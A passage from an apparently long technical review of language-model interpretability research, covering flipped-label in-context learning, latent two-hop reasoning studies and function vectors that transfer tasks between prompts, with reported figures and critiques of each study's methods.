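R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, the margin with natural labels was 5.4 and R was 2.86, so P was about 2.5. Since these are natural logarithms, the examples multiplied the odds of the fitting answer by about 17, and with exchanged labels the meaning of the words divided them by about 13. That left a margin of about 0.3, so the model would seem close to guessing if judged by accuracy alone, even though the examples strongly affected its answers. The figures for the other two models were similar. Because R and P are defined as averages, they can't show whether the conflict itself changes how a model uses the examples.

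### Repetitions on newer models

Recent open models of moderate size still tend to score near chance when the labels in their examples are flipped. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the sentiment of film-review sentences with 92.5% accuracy when given eight correctly labeled examples, and 47.4% when given eight with flipped labels.

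Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't redefine a label from a few examples, but his evidence doesn't establish this. He relies mainly on the finding that no answer was both correct and consistent with the flipped examples, which was guaranteed because the flipped label is always the wrong one. The accuracy scores don't establish a fixed limit either. One flipped example lowered sentiment accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the experiment stopped. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the text as positive or negative, so the examples had to override that instruction as well as the meaning of the labels.

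Other results suggest that the number of examples and the kind of task matter as well as model size. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to follow flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with as few as 1.2 billion weights gained from flipped examples on tasks about the content of a given text, although a gain is a weaker result than a reversal of most answers.

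Models can also favor a label's usual meaning over a definition written in the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave models the codebooks that social scientists use to classify political texts, but attached each definition to a different label. On three datasets, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 3% to 13% of texts and gave the original label for 21% to 56%. The model followed the new definitions substantially more often when the examples agreed with them.

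The outcome also depends on presentation, even in much stronger models. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 500 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a statement supporting a wrong answer. Only the word in front of the statement varied. This changed how often the model adopted the wrong answer by 56 to 84 percentage points in GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two smaller open models. The models adopted it often after "Instruction:" or "Reference:" and much less often after "Example:". The balance between prompt and prior knowledge can therefore shift a great deal while the model and the information stay the same, although this was not a flipped-label experiment.

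### Tasks with open answers

Min and colleagues and Wei and colleagues mainly used classification tasks, where narrowing the output to the possible answers helps a lot. If there are two labels, a random guess between them is right half the time. If the task is to name the capital of Peru, a random guess from the nearly 200 national capitals would be right about 0.5% of the time. Results from classification therefore overstate how much the set of possible outputs alone can help with relational tasks.

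Models can rely very heavily on the labels shown in the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models descriptions of cats and dogs labeled with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". For new descriptions of dogs, four models placed 42% to 67% of the probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that models answer few-shot prompts by retrieving labels from the prompt. This can't be true of all few-shot tasks, because a model that answers "Lima" produces a word that isn't in the prompt.

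Liu also gave all eight examples the label "cat". Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights then recognised descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time. But the rule "always answer cat" fits all eight examples, so the models may have made these errors because they followed the prompt rather than because they failed to learn from it.

For relational tasks, the counterpart of random labels is the shuffled-label prompt, which keeps all the outputs but reassigns them among the inputs. Todd and colleagues use such prompts as a baseline in their search for attention heads. Shuffled capitals might look like this:

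France → Cairo
Japan → Paris
Egypt → Tokyo
Peru →

Every pair is wrong, yet there are countries on the left and capitals on the right. A model that answers "Lima" has recognised the relation without support from any single pair. Shuffled antonyms are harder to recognise:

happy → cold
hot → short
tall → sad
fast →

In a shuffled antonym prompt, all of the words are common adjectives, and nothing indicates that the task is about opposites rather than synonyms or loose associations. Shuffling removes most of the evidence for antonyms but leaves a good deal for capitals. It should also leave much of the evidence for translation, where the outputs are still in another language, and for plurals, where they still have plural endings. The next-letter task resembles antonyms, because its inputs and outputs are both single letters. An average over several shuffled tasks therefore mixes cases where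 the relation is still visible with cases where it isn't.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) supports the distinction between fixed and open answers in models that process speech. Researchers shuffled the outputs in prompts for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models recognised emotions, which come from a short list, about as well as before, but their transcriptions, which have to match a particular recording, became noticeably worse. Both models still kept to the required format.

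### Memorised text or a general procedure

Prompts made of random tokens almost entirely avoid the conflict with word meanings. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used them to test two opposing views of in-context learning. One is that models repeat text from training or text very much like it, and the other is that they run a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works the same way whatever the symbols are. The team tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and several Llama models, with 1,000 prompts per task.

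Four of the six tasks used random tokens. In the first, a copying task, a sequence occurs twice, and the model must supply the token that followed it the first time. The second is a harder version that inserts different random tokens into each occurrence. In the third, the examples show that the answer is always the word at a certain position in a list. In the fourth, the label depends on which of several marker words a list contains, so the model must learn unrelated labels.

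| Task and setting | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, no inserted tokens | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Copying, ten inserted tokens | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Last word of four | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Second word of four | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Two marker words, no distracting words | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Two marker words, ten distracting words | 66.9% | 71.8% |

Pythia models with at least 410 million weights copied random sequences almost perfectly. Such sequences would not have occurred in the training text, so this rules out mere repetition of memorised passages. But copying was worse for rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated frequency from a token's number in the vocabulary, because tokenisers usually give common pieces lower numbers. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76. This contradicts the strong form of Olsson and colleagues' claim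 that induction heads complete a repeated pattern regardless of its tokens. The list task is also a problem for the algorithmic view, because Pythia-12B did no better on the second word than a random choice among four words, which would be right 25% of the time.

The Pythia developers saved checkpoints of each model throughout its 143,000 training steps. The ability to copy tokens appeared suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000, first for common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant after that.

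The remaining two tasks also require knowledge from the weights. Single-word translation improved gradually with both training and model size. In the other task, the model had to answer as if two countries had exchanged capitals. If Canada's capital is now Berlin, Germany's must be Ottawa. The prompt doesn't contain that name, so the model has to recall it and assign it to the wrong country. Performance on this task improved much less steadily.

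Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a general ability to match patterns that still depends on token statistics, rather than memorisation or a symbolic algorithm. The evidence against memorisation is stronger than the evidence against an algorithm. An induction head compares vectors, and the vectors for rare tokens may be poor because the model has had little training on them. A general copying procedure could therefore fail on rare tokens because its inputs are bad. Niu and colleagues also expect that more training or larger models would not remove these limits. But Llama-3.1-8B handled inserted tokens much better than the larger Pythia-12B, so at least the size of the limits depends on a model's design and training.

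### Which computation uses the labels

If researchers change only which label goes with which input, and the model's answers change accordingly, the model must have used the pairings, but several computations could produce that result.

The model might find the examples most similar to the query and reuse their labels. To test how well this strategy could work, Mishra and colleagues prompted the model to label each text using the most similar labelled texts from the training data as examples. This greatly improved accuracy on two of their three datasets. Taking the most common label among the same examples, without the language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. Relabelling the examples also redirected the model's answers, as one would expect if the model does something similar. However, reusing outputs can't explain correct answers about capitals.

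Alternatively, the model might classify the review as it always has and learn from the prompt only which label stands for each of the two sentiments, such as "foo" for positive. Its knowledge of how to judge a review would then come entirely from its weights. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition in this sense. Bayesian accounts go further and treat even choosing an unusual mapping as selecting among tasks from training.

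A model might also work out a new rule from the prompt. To test for this, researchers need rules that the model didn't learn in training, such as the letter order of a permuted alphabet, and queries that don't closely resemble any example in the prompt.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. A model will keep its answer when the labels are flipped if it ignores the pairs, but also if R is large and P is slightly larger. Gao and Gao could distinguish these cases because they measured probabilities and ran every prompt with both assignments of the labels. Min and colleagues compared only the final choices, so the small losses they found don't show that the models ignored the pairs.

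## Two relations in a row without written steps

A model needs one fact from its weights to complete "The capital of Peru is" and two to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer is John Lennon and his spouse is Yoko Ono, but Lennon's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model has to find this middle term, which researchers call the bridge entity, and use it to look up the spouse. In symbols, the answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)), where e₁ is the song, r₁ is "performer" and r₂ is "spouse".

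A model that writes out its reasoning avoids most of the difficulty. Once it has written "John Lennon", the next forward pass has the name as input from the first layer. If the model must answer at once, it has to do both lookups in one pass, finishing the first before it can start the second. A stored list of pairs would be enough to answer the question about Peru, but a correct two-hop answer shows that the model computes in stages, unless it has also memorised that the song goes with Yoko Ono. Most studies state both relations in words instead of showing examples, so the model doesn't have to work out what the task is.

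### One question through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights process such questions. They concentrated on the positions of "Imagine", which ends the description of Lennon, and "is", where the model gives its answer. To find out what a vector in the residual stream contained, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies the vector into a second prompt. This prompt lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in a placeholder, which the vector replaces. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the vector contained information about him.

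In a typical successful run of LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the vector at "Imagine" represents John Lennon by about layer 8. Attention heads in the middle layers then carry information from there to "is". Yoko Ono becomes readable at "is" around layer 17, and the remaining layers raise the score of her name, mainly through their MLPs. The other models show the same order. The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable when the model answered correctly.

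| Model | Layers in total | Middle term, at "Imagine" | Answer, at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

These averages leave out the runs in which Patchscopes never found the middle term. It found the term in only 46% to 75% of the correct runs, depending on the model. In the other correct runs, either the method missed the term or the model reached the answer another way.

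A model can store both facts and still fail because of the order of its layers. Suppose it stores the name of Lennon's wife only in the MLPs of layers 5 and 6. It can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because Lennon's name is in the prompt from the start. In the question about Imagine, the model identifies Lennon only at layer 8, after layers 5 and 6 have run, and later layers don't store the fact. Moving to a later position doesn't help either, because layer 5 at "is" can read only what the first four layers have written at "Imagine".

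Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the pass continue, so that the early layers could run again with the middle term available. At least one back-patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly despite answering correctly when asked for each fact separately. That figure probably overstates how often layer order caused the failure, because a question counts if any choice of layers works, and with many choices some will succeed by accident. If the explanation is right, the middle term should also appear later in failed runs than in successful ones. It did in four of the six models, but it appeared slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

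Wrong answers also suggest that models sometimes complete only the first hop. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 two-hop chains. The models correctly answered nearly all the single-hop questions, but only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions in the first wording. They typically erred by giving the middle term, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

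### Model size and the two hops

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues measured the two hops separately. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, and paired each with a one-hop prompt that had the same answer. For example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" was paired with "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

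To test the first hop, the researchers applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed either the song, to "Thriller", or the relation, from "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the model identifies the singer, his name should score higher with the original prompt than with a changed one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. At the best layer, his name scored higher with the original song than with a different one in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest. It scored higher with the original relation than with the changed one in 63%, 64% and 76% of cases.

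To test the second hop, the researchers shifted the vector slightly in the direction that raised Stevie Wonder's score. If the model uses the middle term, this should move its predictions closer to those for the one-hop prompt. That happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, again against a chance rate of 50%. So the larger models identified the singer more reliably but showed no sign of using that information better.

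Both measures record only the direction of a change, not whether the answer is correct. A tiny shift towards the right prediction therefore counts as much as a large one, and a model can pass both tests and still answer wrongly. The test also changes one layer at a time, so it could miss a computation spread over several. Results varied greatly between relations. The team found strong evidence of both hops together for up to 23% of the prompt types, but almost none for others.

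### Removing the shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question without finding the middle term if its training text links the first term directly to the last. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The middle term is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But many texts mention Johansson together with the United States, which would also be a good guess for any question about an Olympic host country.

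Yang, Kassner and colleagues (November 2024) tried to exclude both shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They started with about 100,000 questions and removed every one whose first and last terms occurred together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232. For each model, they also discarded the questions it answered correctly when the name was missing ("In the year the person was born…"). They then measured the share of the remaining two-hop questions that the model answered correctly, counting only those for which it got both single facts right.

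The best of the 41 models tested did poorly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.6%, although GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Without the safeguards against shortcuts, scores were about three times as high on average.

Scores varied widely with the kind of question. When the middle term was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. Year questions make up 96% of the dataset, because the filter removed most of the others, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on years. The country scores come from no more than 166 questions, but they are hard to reconcile with a general inability to take two steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that models compose facts about countries better because such facts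 appear together, or already combined, more often in training data.

The filter can't rule out every shortcut, because the developers of most of these models don't publish their training text. OLMo 7B is an exception. For 110 suitable questions, it gave both single facts correctly at some point in training. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of the 13 it learned the single facts before the combination. None of its training sequences contained the first and last terms together.

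### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorised answers more reliably by inventing the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned (further trained) four models on these facts. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop questions with answers, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

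Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and combined them fairly well when they wrote out the steps. When they answered immediately, they did no better than chance. In Llama and Qwen, the two open models, researchers could measure the probability of any answer, and the right city was hardly more probable than a city from another test question.

Layer order alone can't explain such a complete failure. If the model stored each fact once, in a random layer, the first fact would come before the second in half of the chains, and accuracy should be about 50%. If it stored each fact in two random layers, at least one copy of the first would come before a copy of the second in five chains out of six. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24,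 but two-hop accuracy stayed close to chance. However, training in stages made the model's recall of single facts less reliable, which weakens this test.

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for instance, that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was Scala. To identify the creator of her favourite language, it then had to recall Martin Odersky from its earlier training. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly. It could recall the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions for which it had both facts. A memorised link can't explain the correct answers, because no text connects Hassan-Virtanen with Odersky.

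Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural, but they only tested cases where the natural fact came second. Its position may matter, judging by the results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) for small transformers trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols. The training data for their eight-layer model included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-hop combinations. The model learned to solve new combinations if the second fact had appeared in combinations during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance.

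Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the model answers a question about one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A single matrix can reproduce almost everything the model does after layer 5. The upper layers therefore do not learn to look up a fact about something the lower layers have just found, unless the training data includes combinations that use such a lookup. When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and ran the whole stack twice, the model solved all the kinds of combination. The second run made the early lookups available again, much as back-patching does.

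This account fits the results of Balesni and colleagues if Llama 3's pretraining had already given it practice in using facts about Scala as a second step. Their experiment can't confirm this, but the reverse arrangement, with a natural first fact and an invented second one, would test it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure with invented people. Models that correctly named a person's friend and gave the friend's birthday almost never combined the two facts for a held-out group.

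### Recent models and longer chains

Some newer models correctly answer a substantial share of two-hop questions without writing out steps. Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Adding a third relation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by a little under half and Claude Opus 4's by more than three quarters.

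A higher score can come from better composition or from more memorised pairs, and a larger model may well have both. Success on three-hop questions is harder to attribute to memory, because a text is less likely to mention both ends of a longer chain. But a model that has memorised a link across two of the three relations needs only one more step, so a correct three-hop answer doesn't prove that the model took all three steps.

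*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. The questions used chains of one to six relations from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and each model was tested only on chains whose individual facts it could recall. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of questions with two relations, but at most 12% once the chain had four. The team removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked non-adjacent terms. This filter is weaker than checking whether the two terms appear in the same document, since many pages about a film also contain facts about its director.

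The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts. Detkov and colleagues replaced all the names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains as distractors. The models then answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. Attention heads in any layer can read a fact from the prompt, so it doesn't matter here which layer stores it. The large loss at two hops therefore seems to come mainly from having to retrieve facts from the weights, not from an inability to take two steps. Accuracy still falls on longer chains, and with six relations the best of the three models scored only 29%.

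Models don't learn even this ability automatically. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. When a question required one of these links, none of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Longer chains also raise doubts about whether models always work through the relations in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four relations. They found the usual order with two relations. But when Llama 3 8B correctly answered questions with four, on average the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first middle term became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. A strict step-by-step procedure would need the middle term before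 it could produce the answer.

The researchers propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and attention in later layers selects among them. A memorised association between the words of the question and the answer would look much the same. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-J, a model from 2021, answered 44% of their two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, while GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions that Yang and colleagues had filtered to remove shortcuts.

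### Swapping the middle term

If a correct answer depends on a middle term, replacing that term inside the model should change the answer predictably. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".

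The researchers first built a replacement for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. For this prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and grouped related ones by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Together, these raised the score of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

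Since the replacement only approximates the real model, the trace is a hypothesis, and the team tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

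Accuracy alone could not have provided this evidence, because a model that had memorised only a link between Dallas and Austin would also answer correctly. Swapping Texas for California should not make such a model output "Sacramento". Patchscopes can show that a middle term is present, but the swap shows that later computation uses it and that the second lookup works for more than one state. Haiku must therefore carry out at least two dependent steps within one forward pass on this route.

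It is less certain how much the original answer depended on that route. The swap shows that the middle term can control the answer when researchers activate it strongly, and replacements that weren't US states needed even stronger activation. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the heads select the information they move. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. A memorised link from Dallas and a lookup through Texas can also both raise the score of "Austin" in the same pass.

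## Function vectors and the transfer of a task between prompts

When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the state changed but the task, naming a capital, stayed the same. Researchers can also transfer the task itself. For example, they can record activations while a model completes a few-shot prompt about antonyms, then add them to a run on a prompt that contains only the word "happy". If the model then answers "sad", the added activations must have carried information that the examples normally provide, since nothing in the second prompt mentions opposites.

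Todd and colleagues did this with function vectors, which they built from the outputs of a small set of attention heads.

### Building a function vector

The method begins by recording what every head usually outputs on the task. For a task t, Todd and colleagues collected 100 prompts with ten examples each, all of which the model answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last position:

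ā_t(l, j) = average of a(l, j) over the correct prompts for task t

Here a(l, j) is the output of head j in layer l. Averaging largely cancels whatever depends on particular examples or queries and keeps what the prompts have in common.

The model then runs on a shuffled-label prompt for the same task, where the correct answer y usually gets a lower probability. The researchers repeat this run with one head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of y rises. They call this gain the head's causal indirect effect:

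CIE(l, j) = P(y | shuffled prompt, a(l, j) replaced by ā_t(l, j)) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

They do this for every head, one at a time, and average the gains over 25 shuffled prompts per task and then over tasks (18 for GPT-J). This gives each head a single score, its average indirect effect. The heads with the highest scores form a set A, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

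v_t = sum of ā_t(l, j) over the heads in A

To use the vector, the researchers add it to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, usually about a third of the way up the stack:

h′(l) = h(l) + v_t

The following numbers are invented. Imagine a model with three heads and a residual stream of two numbers. On a shuffled prompt about capitals that ends in "Peru →", it gives "Lima" a probability of 0.10.

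| Head | Average output, capitals | P(Lima) after replacement | Gain, capitals | Gain, antonyms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

If A contains the best two heads, and their average outputs on capitals prompts are (2, 0) and (1, 3), the function vector for capitals is their sum, (3, 3). If the stream at the last position of a prompt without examples is (1, −2), adding the vector changes it to (4, 1), which the remaining layers then process. The vector for antonyms would be the sum of the same two heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

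In the real models, A contained about 2% of the heads: 10 of 448 in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues chose ten for GPT-J because using more than about ten barely raised accuracy on most tasks. Even the most effective single head raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average in GPT-J and about 0.04 in Llama 2 70B.

Most of the selected heads are in the early-middle or middle layers. At the last position, they attend mainly to the example outputs, such as Paris, Tokyo and Cairo. Three of the ten heads selected in GPT-J also score fairly high on the repeated-token test for induction heads, but others show no induction pattern on random tokens. A high selection score means that a head can carry the task into a prompt that lacks it. Ablation is needed to test whether ordinary few-shot answers also depend on the head.

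### Accuracy with and without the vector

Todd and colleagues average their main results over six tasks, which are finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals. They added the function vector at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
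|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. If a model gets 80 of 100 queries right with ten examples, and 46 of those 80 right with the vector, its score is 57.5%. The table therefore shows how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector reproduces, not how good the model is at the task. When the team dropped this filter for GPT-J, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and barely changed on the rest.

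Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many weights as GPT-J but was no more accurate with the vector. Llama 2 70B is larger than both, but it also had more training data, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 0.4 to 0.5 trillion for the other two.

The vector also works better in prompts with shuffled examples than in prompts with none. Shuffled examples still show the prompt's layout and the kind of word that should follow, and the vector apparently doesn't supply all of this information.

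Scores were lower on 34 further tasks, where the vector brought GPT-J to 46.1% and Llama 2 70B to 74.2% with no examples. After shuffled examples, the models reached 80.4% and 93.0%. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment, athletes' sports and lowercasing the first letter had little effect without examples.

The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. The team inserted words into five sentence openings, added the vector to GPT-J at the last token and at every token it then generated, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. The vector raised the rate of antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7% after *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*, and from 1.5% to 55.2% after *The word "x", means*. Even when the opening introduced a synonym (*The word x can be understood as a synonym for*), the rate rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. For example, GPT-J called "erroneous" a synonym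 for "correct".

Other vectors also worked in sentences, though less consistently. With the past-tense vector, GPT-J produced the right form 67.2% of the time after one opening and 16.1% after another. With the French vector, it sometimes kept writing in French after translating the word, although the prompts used to build the vector contained only word pairs.

### Transferring the whole hidden state

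Hendel and colleagues independently found a related effect at about the same time. They took the entire residual-stream vector at the separator after the examples and used it to replace the vector at the corresponding position in a run without examples. This method doesn't require a search for heads, but the transferred vector also contains any information unrelated to the task that has accumulated at that position.

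Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged the residual stream over antonym prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J and added the result to prompts without examples. The model then produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. When they added such averages at layer 9, accuracy without examples over the six tasks was 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for function vectors. Hendel and colleagues replace the hidden state, whereas adding an average keeps the original state and combines two complete states, so these results aren't a fair measure of Hendel and colleagues' method.

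Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested transferred hidden states and function vectors on four newer models, and neither method was consistently better. On word translation, transferred hidden states scored higher in Qwen3-4B (44% against 0%) and Qwen3-8B (49% against 37%), while function vectors scored higher in Llama 3.2 3B (40% against 30%) and Llama 3.1 8B (64% against 53%). Function vectors may have failed completely in Qwen3-4B partly because every method had only eight examples to work from, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts with ten examples each.

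### A trigger or an answer

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector works like a reference to a function in a computer program. The vector for capitals, for example, would cause later layers to look up the capital of whatever country is in the prompt. Alternatively, the vector could raise the scores of London, Paris and other capitals, and the name of the country would determine which one the model chooses.

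One reason is that the vector stops working when researchers add it in a late layer. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy falls sharply after layer 48 of 80, and in the 13B version it falls between about layers 20 and 25 of 40. The final state is a sum, so a vector added at any layer reaches the unembedding, and one that held the answer should work about as well near the top as lower down. The vectors that Merullo and colleagues studied do work best in late layers, as expected of vectors that change one word directly into another, but function vectors need the layers above them. Part of the decline might have a simpler cause, since the residual stream usually grows longer with depth and a vector of fixed length then changes it less. But that growth is gradual, so it is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

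Another reason is that the same vector produces different answers for different queries. Todd and colleagues measured which tokens gained the most log-probability when they added the capital vector to GPT-J. For South Africa, the first token of "Pretoria" gained the most, 4.7, which multiplies its probability by about 110. "London" gained 1.3, a factor of less than 4. For Syria, the token for "Damascus" gained the most. Since the vector was the same, the particular city must have come from the query and the model's weights. But other South African cities gained nearly as much as Pretoria, with the first token of "Johannesburg" up by 4.2. The vector seems to make the country's cities more likely in general, and the capital slightly more so.

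Antonyms also rule out a simple shift from one word's embedding to another's. Suppose adding a vector v to the embedding of "big" gave that of "small". Since the relation holds both ways, adding v to "small" should give "big":

big + v = small
small + v = big

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero and the words would have the same embedding. The days of the week raise the same problem, because seven steps forward lead back to the first day. Function vectors still work in both cases. With the "next item" vector, GPT-J answered "Monday" for Sunday, "January" for December and "a" for z.

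The argument from vocabulary is less conclusive. Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to the function vector to get a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens. They then built new vectors that matched either the top 100 tokens or the whole distribution, and used them in place of the original. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy without examples.

| Task | Top decoded words | Function vector | Matching the top 100 | Matching all tokens |
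|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | mostly fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

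For most tasks, matching only the top words is clearly not enough to restore the vector's effect. Capitals are a partial exception, perhaps because the query already makes cities in one country more likely, so raising the probability of all capitals helps to single out the right one. Matching all the tokens restored nearly the full effect for French. This is little evidence that the French vector works by promoting vocabulary, because its decoded tokens were mostly meaningless. More likely, the 50,000 probabilities determine most of the properties of a vector with only 4,096 numbers, so the new vector was close to a copy of the original.

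If function vectors refer to procedures, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They took vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and calculated a vector for a fourth task:

last capital = first capital + last copy − first copy

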